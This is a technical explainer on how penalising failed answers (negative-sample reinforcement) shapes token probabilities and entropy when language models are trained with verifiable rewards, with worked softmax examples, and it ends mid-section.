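# Negative-sample reinforcement: what penalising failed answers does when language models are trained to reason

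## Training on checked answers: successes, failures and the signals they produce

Negative-sample reinforcement trains a language model by lowering the probability of its wrong answers. It is one half of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way of teaching models to solve mathematics and programming problems. In RLVR, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks every final answer. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. Reinforcing successes helps because it amounts to practising on worked solutions. The effect of penalising failures is harder to understand, because a failed attempt shows one way of going wrong without showing a correct solution. Most of the evidence about this effect comes from training open models on mathematics, and these models have 0.5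 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a number or a symbol. Take a simple problem: eggs come in boxes of 12, someone buys 3 boxes and breaks 4 eggs, and the question is how many whole eggs remain. Suppose the model has so far written "12 × 3 = 36, and 36". It now computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

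$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'})}$$

If only three tokens had a realistic chance, say a minus sign with logit 2, a plus sign with logit 1 and a multiplication sign with logit 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model samples the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation for the token after that. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a training step that lowers one of them must raise others.

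The probability of a whole response $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which the literature calls the policy. Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, small changes in each one can greatly change the probability of a long response. A 200-token response has a probability of about 13% if each token has probability 0.99, but less than 2% if each has probability 0.98.

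### The checker

Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout, a sample or a response. The reward is the checker's verdict on that attempt, expressed as a number. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 for anything else, while *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses +1 and −1. For programming problems, the checker can be a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on inputs with known correct outputs. Nobody has to grade responses by hand or train a second model to do it.

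Checking only the final answer gives a very coarse signal. Suppose a rollout for the egg problem reads "12 × 3 = 36, and 36 + 4 = 40". The multiplication is right and the last step is wrong, but the checker compares only the 40 with the reference answer of 32, so every token gets the same bad mark. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes failed rollouts from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, including one that was nearly correct and another that had the right answer in the wrong format. A "failed sample" is therefore a rollout that the checker marks wrong, whatever the quality of its reasoning. Conversely, a rollout that reaches 32 through bad reasoning counts as a success.

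### REINFORCE

Training should raise the expected reward, which is the reward of each possible response weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big(\sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)$$

Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible responses. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round the problem with one identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting it puts a factor of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ back in front of every term, so the gradient becomes an average over responses drawn from the model itself. The logarithm also turns the product over tokens into a sum:

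$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big(r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The training program samples rollouts, computes for each token the parameter change that would make that token more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward. A reward of +1 moves the parameters in the direction that makes the rollout's tokens more probable, and a reward of −1 moves them in the opposite direction.

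Most implementations replace the raw reward with an advantage, $A$, which is the reward minus a baseline that estimates the model's expected reward on that problem. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. It also affects which responses the updates make more likely and which they make less likely. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a failed response contributes nothing to the update. With a baseline of 0.25, every failed response has an advantage of −0.25, so the update lowers the probability of its tokens. Deng and colleagues call the part of an update that comes from negative advantages the "negative gradient". Whether a training run has one depends on choices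 such as the baseline as much as on the checker.

### PPO: reusing rollouts safely

Generating rollouts costs a lot of computing time, so it is wasteful to make one update from a batch and throw the batch away. Zhu and colleagues, for example, sampled 8 rollouts for each of 1,024 problems and then updated the model in mini-batches of 256. After the first of those updates, the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts. The correction is the importance ratio, a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it:

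$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Weighting each advantage by this ratio approximates the update that fresh rollouts would have given, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. The approximation gets worse as the two models drift apart. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps on the same data often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy, PPO, maximises a clipped objective, averaged over tokens:

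$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.40 when the model sampled it. The objective stops rewarding increases in that probability above 0.48 if the token's advantage is positive, and decreases below 0.32 if it is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, it does not bound the ratio, and updates from other tokens can still carry a probability past the limit.

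Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty, and 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$. These were small networks learning to control simulated bodies, but researchers also use 0.2 when training language models, as Zhu and colleagues do.

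PPO calculates advantages using a value model, a second network that estimates from a partly written response how much reward will follow. In principle, this gives different tokens in one response different advantages. But the value model takes a lot of memory and compute, because it is usually about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to train well when the only reward comes at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave both reasons for dropping the value model.

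### GRPO: grading each attempt against the others

The replacement in *DeepSeekMath* was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping but computes the baseline from other attempts at the same problem. For each problem the model writes a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

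Every token of the rollout receives this one number. The objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model (the KL term). Later work on reasoning often makes this penalty very small or drops it.

Suppose the model attempts the egg problem 8 times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the normalisation cancels any shift or stretch of the reward scale. As *OR Else* (2026) mentions, the exact values depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 inside the square root gives about +1.62 and −0.54.

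The two successes together weigh as much as the six failures, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 both come to about 3.46. The balance holds for every mixed group, so the rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage per rollout:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
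| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

GRPO thus penalises a failure most heavily on problems that the model nearly always solves. On a problem that it never solves, every reward equals the mean, so the eight failures provide no training signal. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that it gives extra weight to problems where the rollouts mostly agree. But without it, problems with many failures and a few successes count for less, and those may be the most useful for training.

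The push on a single token depends on which rollouts contain it. If all eight begin with the same text, "12 × 3 = 36", the two pushes of +1.73 from the successes and the six of −0.58 from the failures cancel on those tokens. If one of the successes starts differently, the multiplication gets only one positive push, and the sum is negative even though the multiplication is correct. The push can also depend on the length of the response. *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a failed response of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in one of 100 tokens. Deng and colleagues remove this difference by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group.

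### Entropy and pass@k

A model can become more accurate and less varied at once, so researchers measure the two separately. For variety they often use entropy, which describes how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$$

The distribution of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the egg problem has an entropy of about 0.83, using natural logarithms. An even split between the three tokens would give 1.10, the maximum for three options, and a split of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.11. When entropy averaged over many positions falls during training, repeated attempts at a problem tend to come out alike. Entropy is an imperfect measure of how much the reasoning varies, since a model can vary its wording a great deal while using the same method every time.

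Pass@k is closer to what people care about: the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The obvious way to estimate it is to make $k$ attempts per problem and count, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate a larger number $n$ of samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

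$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. With 8 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k = 4$, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.786$. A shortcut uses the success rate of 0.25 to compute $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.684$, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased downward.

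Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is what matters to someone who asks only once. Pass@k at large $k$ depends on whether the model has any realistic chance of reaching a correct answer. Chen and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter Codex model has a 0.9 chance of success per attempt on one of their example programming problems and a 0.005 chance on another. A hundred attempts would solve the harder one about 39% of the time. If training raised the chance on the easy problem to 0.99 and reduced the chance on the hard one to zero, average pass@1 across the two would rise from 0.45 to about 0.50. Average pass@100 would fall from about 0.70 to 0.50, because the model would no longer occasionally solve the hard problem.

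*DeepSeekMath* reported a milder version of this. Reinforcement learning raised its model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7% and improved the accuracy of majority votes over many samples, but it did not improve pass@k. The training seemed to make the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce.

A high pass@k is useful in a product only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. A version of Codex with further training on correct standalone functions solved 77.5% of problems when unit tests were used to choose among 100 samples, but 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was chosen. In RLVR, the checker is always available to identify correct attempts, so a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts can still provide a success to learn from.

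### Splitting the objective in two

With rewards of +1 and −1, the expected reward separates into a sum over correct responses and a sum over incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues write the halves as two losses to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big(\sum_{y:\, r=+1} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = +\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big(\sum_{y:\, r=-1} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)$$

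Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) minimises only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$, which trains the model on correct rollouts and raises their probability. Negative sample reinforcement (NSR) minimises only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}$, which trains it on failed rollouts and lowers their probability. Both use rollouts sampled from the model being trained. GRPO's group normalisation would make every advantage zero in a batch that contains only failures, because the rewards are all the same. Zhu and colleagues therefore switch the normalisation off and use the raw reward of +1 or −1.

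The two halves of the objective, rewarding correct responses and penalising incorrect ones, are equivalent when each is summed exactly over all possible responses. Every response is either correct or incorrect, so any probability that incorrect responses lose goes to correct ones. Real training uses only a handful of sampled responses per problem, and then it matters a great deal whether the model is updated on its successes or its failures.

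NSR weakens a behaviour by penalising it, which a psychologist would call punishment. In psychology, "negative reinforcement" means strengthening a behaviour by taking away something unpleasant, as when a car stops beeping once the driver fastens the seat belt. The "reinforcement" in NSR comes from "reinforcement learning", and "negative" refers to the sign of the reward.

*DeepSeekMath* contains an early hint that the penalty helps. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed a method that trained on newly generated correct responses and ignored incorrect ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because GRPO also used graded scores from a trained reward model, while the other method treated all correct responses alike.

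Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty by training a model only to avoid its own failed answers. The model improved on the base model and often matched PPO and GRPO. Deng and colleagues, also in 2025, found that the penalty can do damage. Under GRPO, the probability of some correct responses barely rose or even fell. They named this effect lazy likelihood displacement and traced it to failed responses that resemble the correct ones. The same kind of update produced both results, so any account of what penalising failures does has to explain both.

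## What lowering the probability of one token does to the others

Both results start with lowering the probability of each token in a failed response. Where the lost probability goes depends on how confident the model was and which token was in the failed response. The penalty can spread probability over several alternatives or concentrate it further on the token that was already most likely.

### The gradient of a single penalty

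Call the sampled token $y$. The logarithm of its softmax probability is

$$\log \pi_y = z_y - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u)$$

The first term depends only on the token's own logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_v$ is $\exp(z_v)/\sum_u \exp(z_u)$, which is just $\pi_v$. So the gradient of $\log \pi_y$ is $1 - \pi_y$ for the token's own logit and $-\pi_v$ for every other one. A penalty moves the logits against this gradient. With a step of size $\eta$,

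$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,\pi_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

The penalised token's logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability. The rises add up to the size of the fall.

This calculation assumes that training can adjust each logit at one position independently. Training actually changes parameters that produce the logits at every position of every response, so the calculation describes the direct effect of a penalty but leaves out the side effects.

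A token's probability depends on its logit relative to the others, so one more step is needed. For a small update, the change in a token's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the average change, weighted by probability:

$$\Delta \log \pi_v = \Delta z_v - \sum_u \pi_u\, \Delta z_u$$

In the egg problem, the model has written "12 × 3 = 36, and 36" and should continue with a minus sign. Suppose it gives the wrong plus sign a probability of 0.6, the minus sign 0.3 and the multiplication sign 0.1. It samples the plus sign, reaches 40 and fails. The penalty changes the three logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1 times the step size. Subtracting their probability-weighted average, −0.14, gives the changes in log-probability, which are −0.26, +0.44 and +0.24 times the step size. With a step of 0.1, the probabilities go from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.584, 0.313 and 0.102. Entropy rises,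 and the minus sign gains the most because it was the second most likely token, although nothing in the update identified it as correct.

### Three properties, and how an entropy bonus differs

Zhu and colleagues draw three conclusions from this kind of analysis, one of which is that NSR barely affects tokens the model is confident in. If a token has probability 0.99, its logit falls by only 0.01 times the step size, so penalising failed answers does little damage to the ordinary grammar and notation in them. But the formula is the same whether or not the token is correct. If the model wrote the wrong plus sign with probability 0.99, the penalty would hardly lower that either. The decrease grows as the token's probability falls, reaching 0.1 times the step size at a probability of 0.9 and 0.4 times at 0.6, so correcting a confident mistake starts slowly and speeds up.

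The probability taken from the penalised token goes mostly to the tokens that were already most likely. The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a soft reranking guided by the model's prior beliefs. Because this proportionality applies to logits rather than probabilities, the likelier alternatives gain more than a proportional share of the freed probability. The minus sign held three quarters of the probability not assigned to the plus sign, but it received about 85% of what the plus sign lost. If both logits had risen equally, the minus sign would have stayed three times as likely as the multiplication sign. Favouring the likelier alternatives helps if the model's second most likely token is usually right, because the penalty then tends to raise the probability of the correct token.

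Their remaining conclusion is that NSR stops updating the model on a problem once every rollout solves it, so the model does not keep growing more confident about an answer it has already mastered. This follows from training only on failed responses and would be true of any function that turned logits into probabilities. Each rollout receives either no penalty or the full one, so even if only one in eight fails, every token of that response is penalised in full.

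An entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that rewards spread-out predictions, is the more familiar way to keep a model's outputs varied. Zhu and colleagues derive its gradient for comparison:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi_v\,(\log \pi_v + H)$$

Since $-H$ is the average log-probability, the bonus lowers the logits of tokens whose log-probability is above this average and raises the logits of the rest. When the plus, minus and multiplication signs have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bonus changes their logits by −0.23, +0.09 and +0.14. The penalty on the plus sign changes them by −0.40, +0.30 and +0.10. The bonus gives the largest increase to the multiplication sign, the least probable of the three, while the penalty gives it to the minus sign.

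The bonus also does not depend on the checker's verdict, so it pushes down a confident token in a correct response just as it does in a failed one. At a position with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the bonus pushes the top logit down by 0.09, and a penalty on that token pushes it down by 0.02. The actual sizes depend on the bonus's weight in the objective. Zhu and colleagues warn that a bonus may promote completely implausible tokens because they are unlikely. However, the direct push on a one-in-a-million token is tiny, because the formula includes the factor $\pi_v$. They added a bonus with a coefficient of 0.0001 to every method they compared, including NSR, so it cannot explain the differences between the methods.

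Zhu and colleagues argue that the analysis carries over to PPO and GRPO. Clipping can shrink or remove a token's gradient but doesn't reverse it, and GRPO's normalised advantages keep the sign of the raw reward. PPO's value model complicates this a little, because a token that did better than expected can get a positive advantage even in a response that fails.

### An extra factor for rare tokens

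Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability of the sampled token, whereas the derivation above differentiates its logarithm. Since $\nabla \pi_y = \pi_y \nabla \log \pi_y$, each change in a logit is multiplied by $\pi_y$ in their formulas. The penalised logit falls by $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$, and the logit of every other token $v$ rises by $\pi_y \pi_v$.

The factor $\pi_y$ belongs in the exact objective, but REINFORCE omits it from the update because sampling already accounts for it, since the model produces likely responses more often. Including $\pi_y$ in the update for a sampled response counts it twice.

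The loss that Zhu and colleagues implemented instead uses the importance ratio $\rho$, whose gradient is $\rho\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. In the first update after the model generates a batch, the ratio is 1, so the gradient is that of the log-probability. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, write the GRPO gradient in the same form, as the ratio times the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, or zero where clipping applies. Over later updates on the same batch, a penalised token's ratio usually falls a little, which reduces the token's contribution to the gradient.

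For likely tokens the two formulas nearly agree, but for rare tokens they are far apart:

| Probability of the penalised token | Fall in its logit, printed analysis | Fall in its logit, first update with the implemented loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The factor multiplies all the logit changes at a position equally, so their directions stay the same and confident tokens are still protected. Rare tokens are not protected in the implemented loss, where the push on a token's logit gets stronger the less likely the token was. If a failed response contains a token with a probability of 0.001, the push on its logit is a hundred times as large as for a token at 0.99. The printed formula instead implies that a penalty has its largest effect at a probability of 0.5 and very little at either extreme.

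### The squeezing effect

The large push on a rare token matters because it also changes the probabilities of the other tokens. Suppose the model is now confidently wrong, giving the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the minus and multiplication signs 0.05 each. It samples the multiplication sign and fails. In units of the step size, the penalty lowers that sign's logit by 0.95 and raises the plus sign's by 0.9 and the minus sign's by 0.05. The average change, weighted by probability, is +0.765. Subtracting this average from each logit change gives the change in log-probability, which is −1.72 for the multiplication sign, +0.14 for the plus sign and −0.72 for the minus sign.

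The correct token loses probability even though its logit rises, because the logit of the most likely wrong token rises much more. With a step of 0.1, penalising one wrong token raises the probability of another, the plus sign, from 0.90 to about 0.911, and lowers that of the correct minus sign from 0.05 to about 0.047.

The table compares this update with the earlier one. It also shows what happens if the confidently wrong model samples its most likely token instead. All changes are per unit of step size.

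| Probabilities of +, −, × | Penalised token | Change in log-probability of +, −, × | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | + | −0.26, +0.44, +0.24 | +0.13 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | × | +0.14, −0.72, −1.72 | −0.35 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | + | −0.02, +0.14, +0.14 | +0.04 |

A general rule covers all three rows. Substituting the logit changes into the formula for log-probabilities shows that an alternative $v$ gains exactly when

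$$\pi_v + \pi_y > \sum_u \pi_u^2$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent draws would give the same token. It is close to 1 when the model is confident, and it never exceeds the highest probability in the distribution. Penalising the most likely token therefore never lowers the probability of an alternative, at least for small steps, and the most likely token always becomes more likely when a different token is penalised. If the model is confident and both the penalised token and the alternative are rare, the alternative becomes less likely.

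Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Lowering the probability of an unlikely output also moves probability from the other unlikely outputs to the most likely one. They were studying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Researchers had noticed that running DPO for too long made even the preferred responses less likely, and the paper offers the squeezing effect as the explanation. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), attributes the problem to "improperly applied gradient ascent" and extends the framework to GRPO.

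*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a later paper on models that process images as well as text, reports that squeezing in DPO occurs with "easy negatives", where the loss is already small but the gradient from the rejected response remains disproportionately large. The bottom rows of the table of logit changes show the same situation, where hardly any probability is left to remove but the push is near its maximum.

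How much of this applies to NSR depends on where the responses come from. Ren and Sutherland discuss off-policy DPO, which trains on responses that the current model did not generate. These can include many responses that the model would almost never write, and training lowers the probability of each one. NSR samples its failures from the model itself, so a token with probability 0.05 appears only about once in twenty draws at that position.

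Assume that, for the confidently wrong model, the plus and multiplication signs always lead to failure and the minus sign always leads to success. In 90% of draws the model samples the plus sign, and the penalty raises the minus sign's log-probability by 0.135. In 5% it samples the multiplication sign, and the penalty lowers the minus sign's log-probability by 0.715. In the remaining 5% it answers correctly and NSR makes no update. On average, the minus sign gains about 0.086 per draw and the plus sign loses about 0.007, because the frequent penalties on the plus sign outweigh the squeezing that occurs when the multiplication sign is penalised.

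That average is over many draws from the same position. A training batch contains only a few rollouts per problem, and once their wording diverges, most positions occur in only one of them. Even if eight rollouts all passed through this position, the chance that at least one would have the multiplication sign there is about 34%. Squeezing in on-policy training is therefore partly due to sampling noise, and more rollouts would reduce it.

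Even without sampling noise, penalising failures can make the model less varied at positions where it is already usually right. Suppose the favourite, at 0.9, is correct, one rare token is an error, and the other rare token begins a different but valid solution. NSR never penalises the favourite, because it never appears in a failure. It penalises only the rare error, and each penalty also lowers the probability of the valid alternative. More sampling would not help, because the average update itself moves probability away from the alternative.

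### Changing the penalty for likely and unlikely tokens

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained models on both successes and failures, selected the 20% of tokens with the highest or the lowest probability, and multiplied their advantages by 0.2 or 5. They did this separately for correct and failed responses so they could see how each group contributed to entropy.

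In failed responses, stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it. In correct responses, extra reward for likely tokens made entropy fall faster, and extra reward for unlikely tokens made it rise. The softmax calculation predicts all four results.

| Token | Reward in a correct response | Penalty in a failed response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
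| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Tang and colleagues scaled by 0.2 or 5, which is a large change, to make the effects easier to see. They also varied the share of selected tokens from 5% to 50% in a test that reduced the reward for unlikely tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct responses. The share affected how quickly the changes happened but not the overall trend. These experiments establish the direction of each effect but don't measure how much squeezing occurs in an ordinary run.

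Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with tokens selected by the entropy of the distribution at their position. In failed responses, stronger penalties at positions where the model was uncertain slowed the fall in entropy, while stronger penalties where it was confident sped it up. The second result seems odd because the sampled token at a confident position is usually the likely one, and penalising likely tokens raises entropy. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learns to suppress confident errors and becomes more certain as a result.

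The distribution of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 suggests another explanation. Penalising the most likely token raises entropy by 0.04 per unit of step size, while penalising one of the rare tokens lowers it by 0.35, about nine times as much. The rare tokens together make up a tenth of draws, so the two effects would cancel exactly if every draw were penalised. Entropy falls if the rare tokens lead to failed answers even slightly more often than the most likely token does, which is plausible where a model is confident for good reason. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both of their results.

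### The covariance account of entropy

The same reasoning gives a formula for the change in entropy at any position. Multiplying each logit's change by the entropy gradient above and adding up the results gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi_v\,(\log \pi_v + H)\,\Delta z_v = -\,\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi_v,\; \Delta z_v\big)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when training raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it raises the logits of unlikely ones. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives the same relation for whole responses, using the change in a response's log-probability instead of the change in a logit.

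Ganqu Cui and colleagues used this relation to explain RLVR in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which they summarise in *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training library verl. In policy-gradient training, the logit updates correlate with the advantages, so the change in entropy depends on whether the model's likely tokens also earn high advantages. Cui and colleagues found that they generally do. The covariance stayed positive during training, and entropy kept falling. A model that is mostly right about which token is best becomes more certain under reinforcement learning because training reinforces the tokens it already favours.

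Penalties can therefore raise or lower entropy. If every token the model might choose at a position led to failure equally often, the penalties there would cancel on average. Entropy rises when the likely token leads to failure more often than the alternatives, as it does when the model is confidently wrong. It falls when the likely token leads to failure less often, as it does when the model is confidently right and is penalised only for rare mistakes.

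Hao and colleagues find the same four combinations of rewarded or penalised and likely or unlikely tokens, and add a line dividing likely from unlikely. In their formula, the effect of a token changes sign where $\log \pi_v = -H$, or where its probability equals $e^{-H}$. For the distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this is about 0.41, so the plus sign at 0.6 counts as likely. For 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is about 0.67, so both alternatives count as unlikely. The dividing line therefore depends on how sure the model is at that position, and a token with probability 0.3 could fall on either side.

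The covariance account has done badly at predicting how entropy changes from one training step to the next. Hao and colleagues compared the estimate of Cui and colleagues with the measured change in entropy in GRPO runs on three models. The rank correlations were 0.04, 0.08 and 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their own token-level formula achieved 0.65, 0.72 and 0.61. They attribute the difference to the earlier estimate's assumption that entropy is the same across all problems in a batch.

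*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports generally weak correlations and suggests that the optimiser may be the cause. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but Tang and colleagues, like many others, train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update according to its recent gradients. The logits therefore do not change by the amounts the theory predicts. The two explanations are compatible. Both suggest that changes in the logits cannot be reliably inferred from advantages alone, though the covariance formula still holds for any small change in the logits.

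Cui and colleagues also used the account to design two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrict the updates of tokens with high covariance. By the time the baseline's entropy had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KL-Cov averaged 40.6% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.6% with GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% with GRPO.

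A later comparison makes high entropy look less reliable as a goal. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with several such methods and found that their benchmark rankings did not match their entropy rankings. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still scored 61% on the MATH500 benchmark at 3 billion parameters and 71% at 7 billion. Clip-Cov had the best average at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its MATH500 score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. By then almost every rollout was failing, and most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens that Clip-Cov would restrict.

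## Why updates from failures and updates from successes differ

The equivalence of rewarding successes and penalising failures takes one line of algebra. Let $P$ be the total probability that the model gives to correct responses to a problem. Failed responses have the remaining $1-P$, so for a single problem the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -P, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = 1 - P$$

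The losses differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient. If training could compute that gradient exactly, a model trained only on successes and a model trained only on failures would change in the same way. The equality follows from Zhu and colleagues' definitions, although they don't state it. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where they point out that the two methods differ only in the baseline, which does not affect the expected gradient. They conclude that both should learn similarly from large batches.

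In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, PSR made the model's outputs much less varied, while NSR largely kept their variety. This difference must come from how real training departs from the exact gradient. The most basic departure is that training uses only a few sampled responses.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a problem. A (probability 0.5) and B (0.2) are both correct but use different methods, and C (0.3) is wrong. If each response counts as a single token with its own logit, the softmax gradient gives the updates below. The last column uses a step size of 1, ten times that of the earlier examples, to make the changes easy to see.

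| Response sampled | Chance | Method that uses it | Change in logits of A, B, C | New probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | PSR | +0.5, −0.2, −0.3 | 0.68, 0.14, 0.18 |
| B | 0.2 | PSR | −0.5, +0.8, −0.3 | 0.31, 0.46, 0.23 |
| C | 0.3 | NSR | +0.5, +0.2, −0.7 | 0.68, 0.20, 0.12 |

Weighting each PSR row by its probability gives an expected change of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.15 for the logit of A. The same calculation gives +0.06 for B and −0.21 for C. NSR has only one row, and weighting it by its probability of 0.3 gives the same three expected changes.

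When a PSR step samples A, it pushes B down from 0.20 to 0.14, even though B is also correct, and a step that samples B pushes A down. An NSR step raises the logits of both, because it penalises a different response.

Even the expected update, which both methods share, favours A over B. The expected change in a correct response's logit is $\pi_v(1-P)$, which is larger for the more likely response. If we follow the exact gradient, with no sampling noise, in tiny steps until C's probability is 0.01, A reaches 0.90 and B reaches 0.09. A's share of the correct probability rises from 71% to 91%. NSR follows the same path in this example because C is the only possible failure. Training on failures therefore does not guarantee that a less common correct method keeps its share.

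### How sampling noise picks a favourite

PSR adds noise to this shared drift. Suppose C has practically disappeared and the model now gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. NSR stops because it has no failures left to penalise, but PSR keeps updating on every rollout. Sampling A widens the gap between the logits of A and B by 0.6 times the step size, and sampling B narrows it by 1.4 times the step size. The expected gradient is zero, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4, but each step still moves the gap, and later updates have no tendency to reverse the move.

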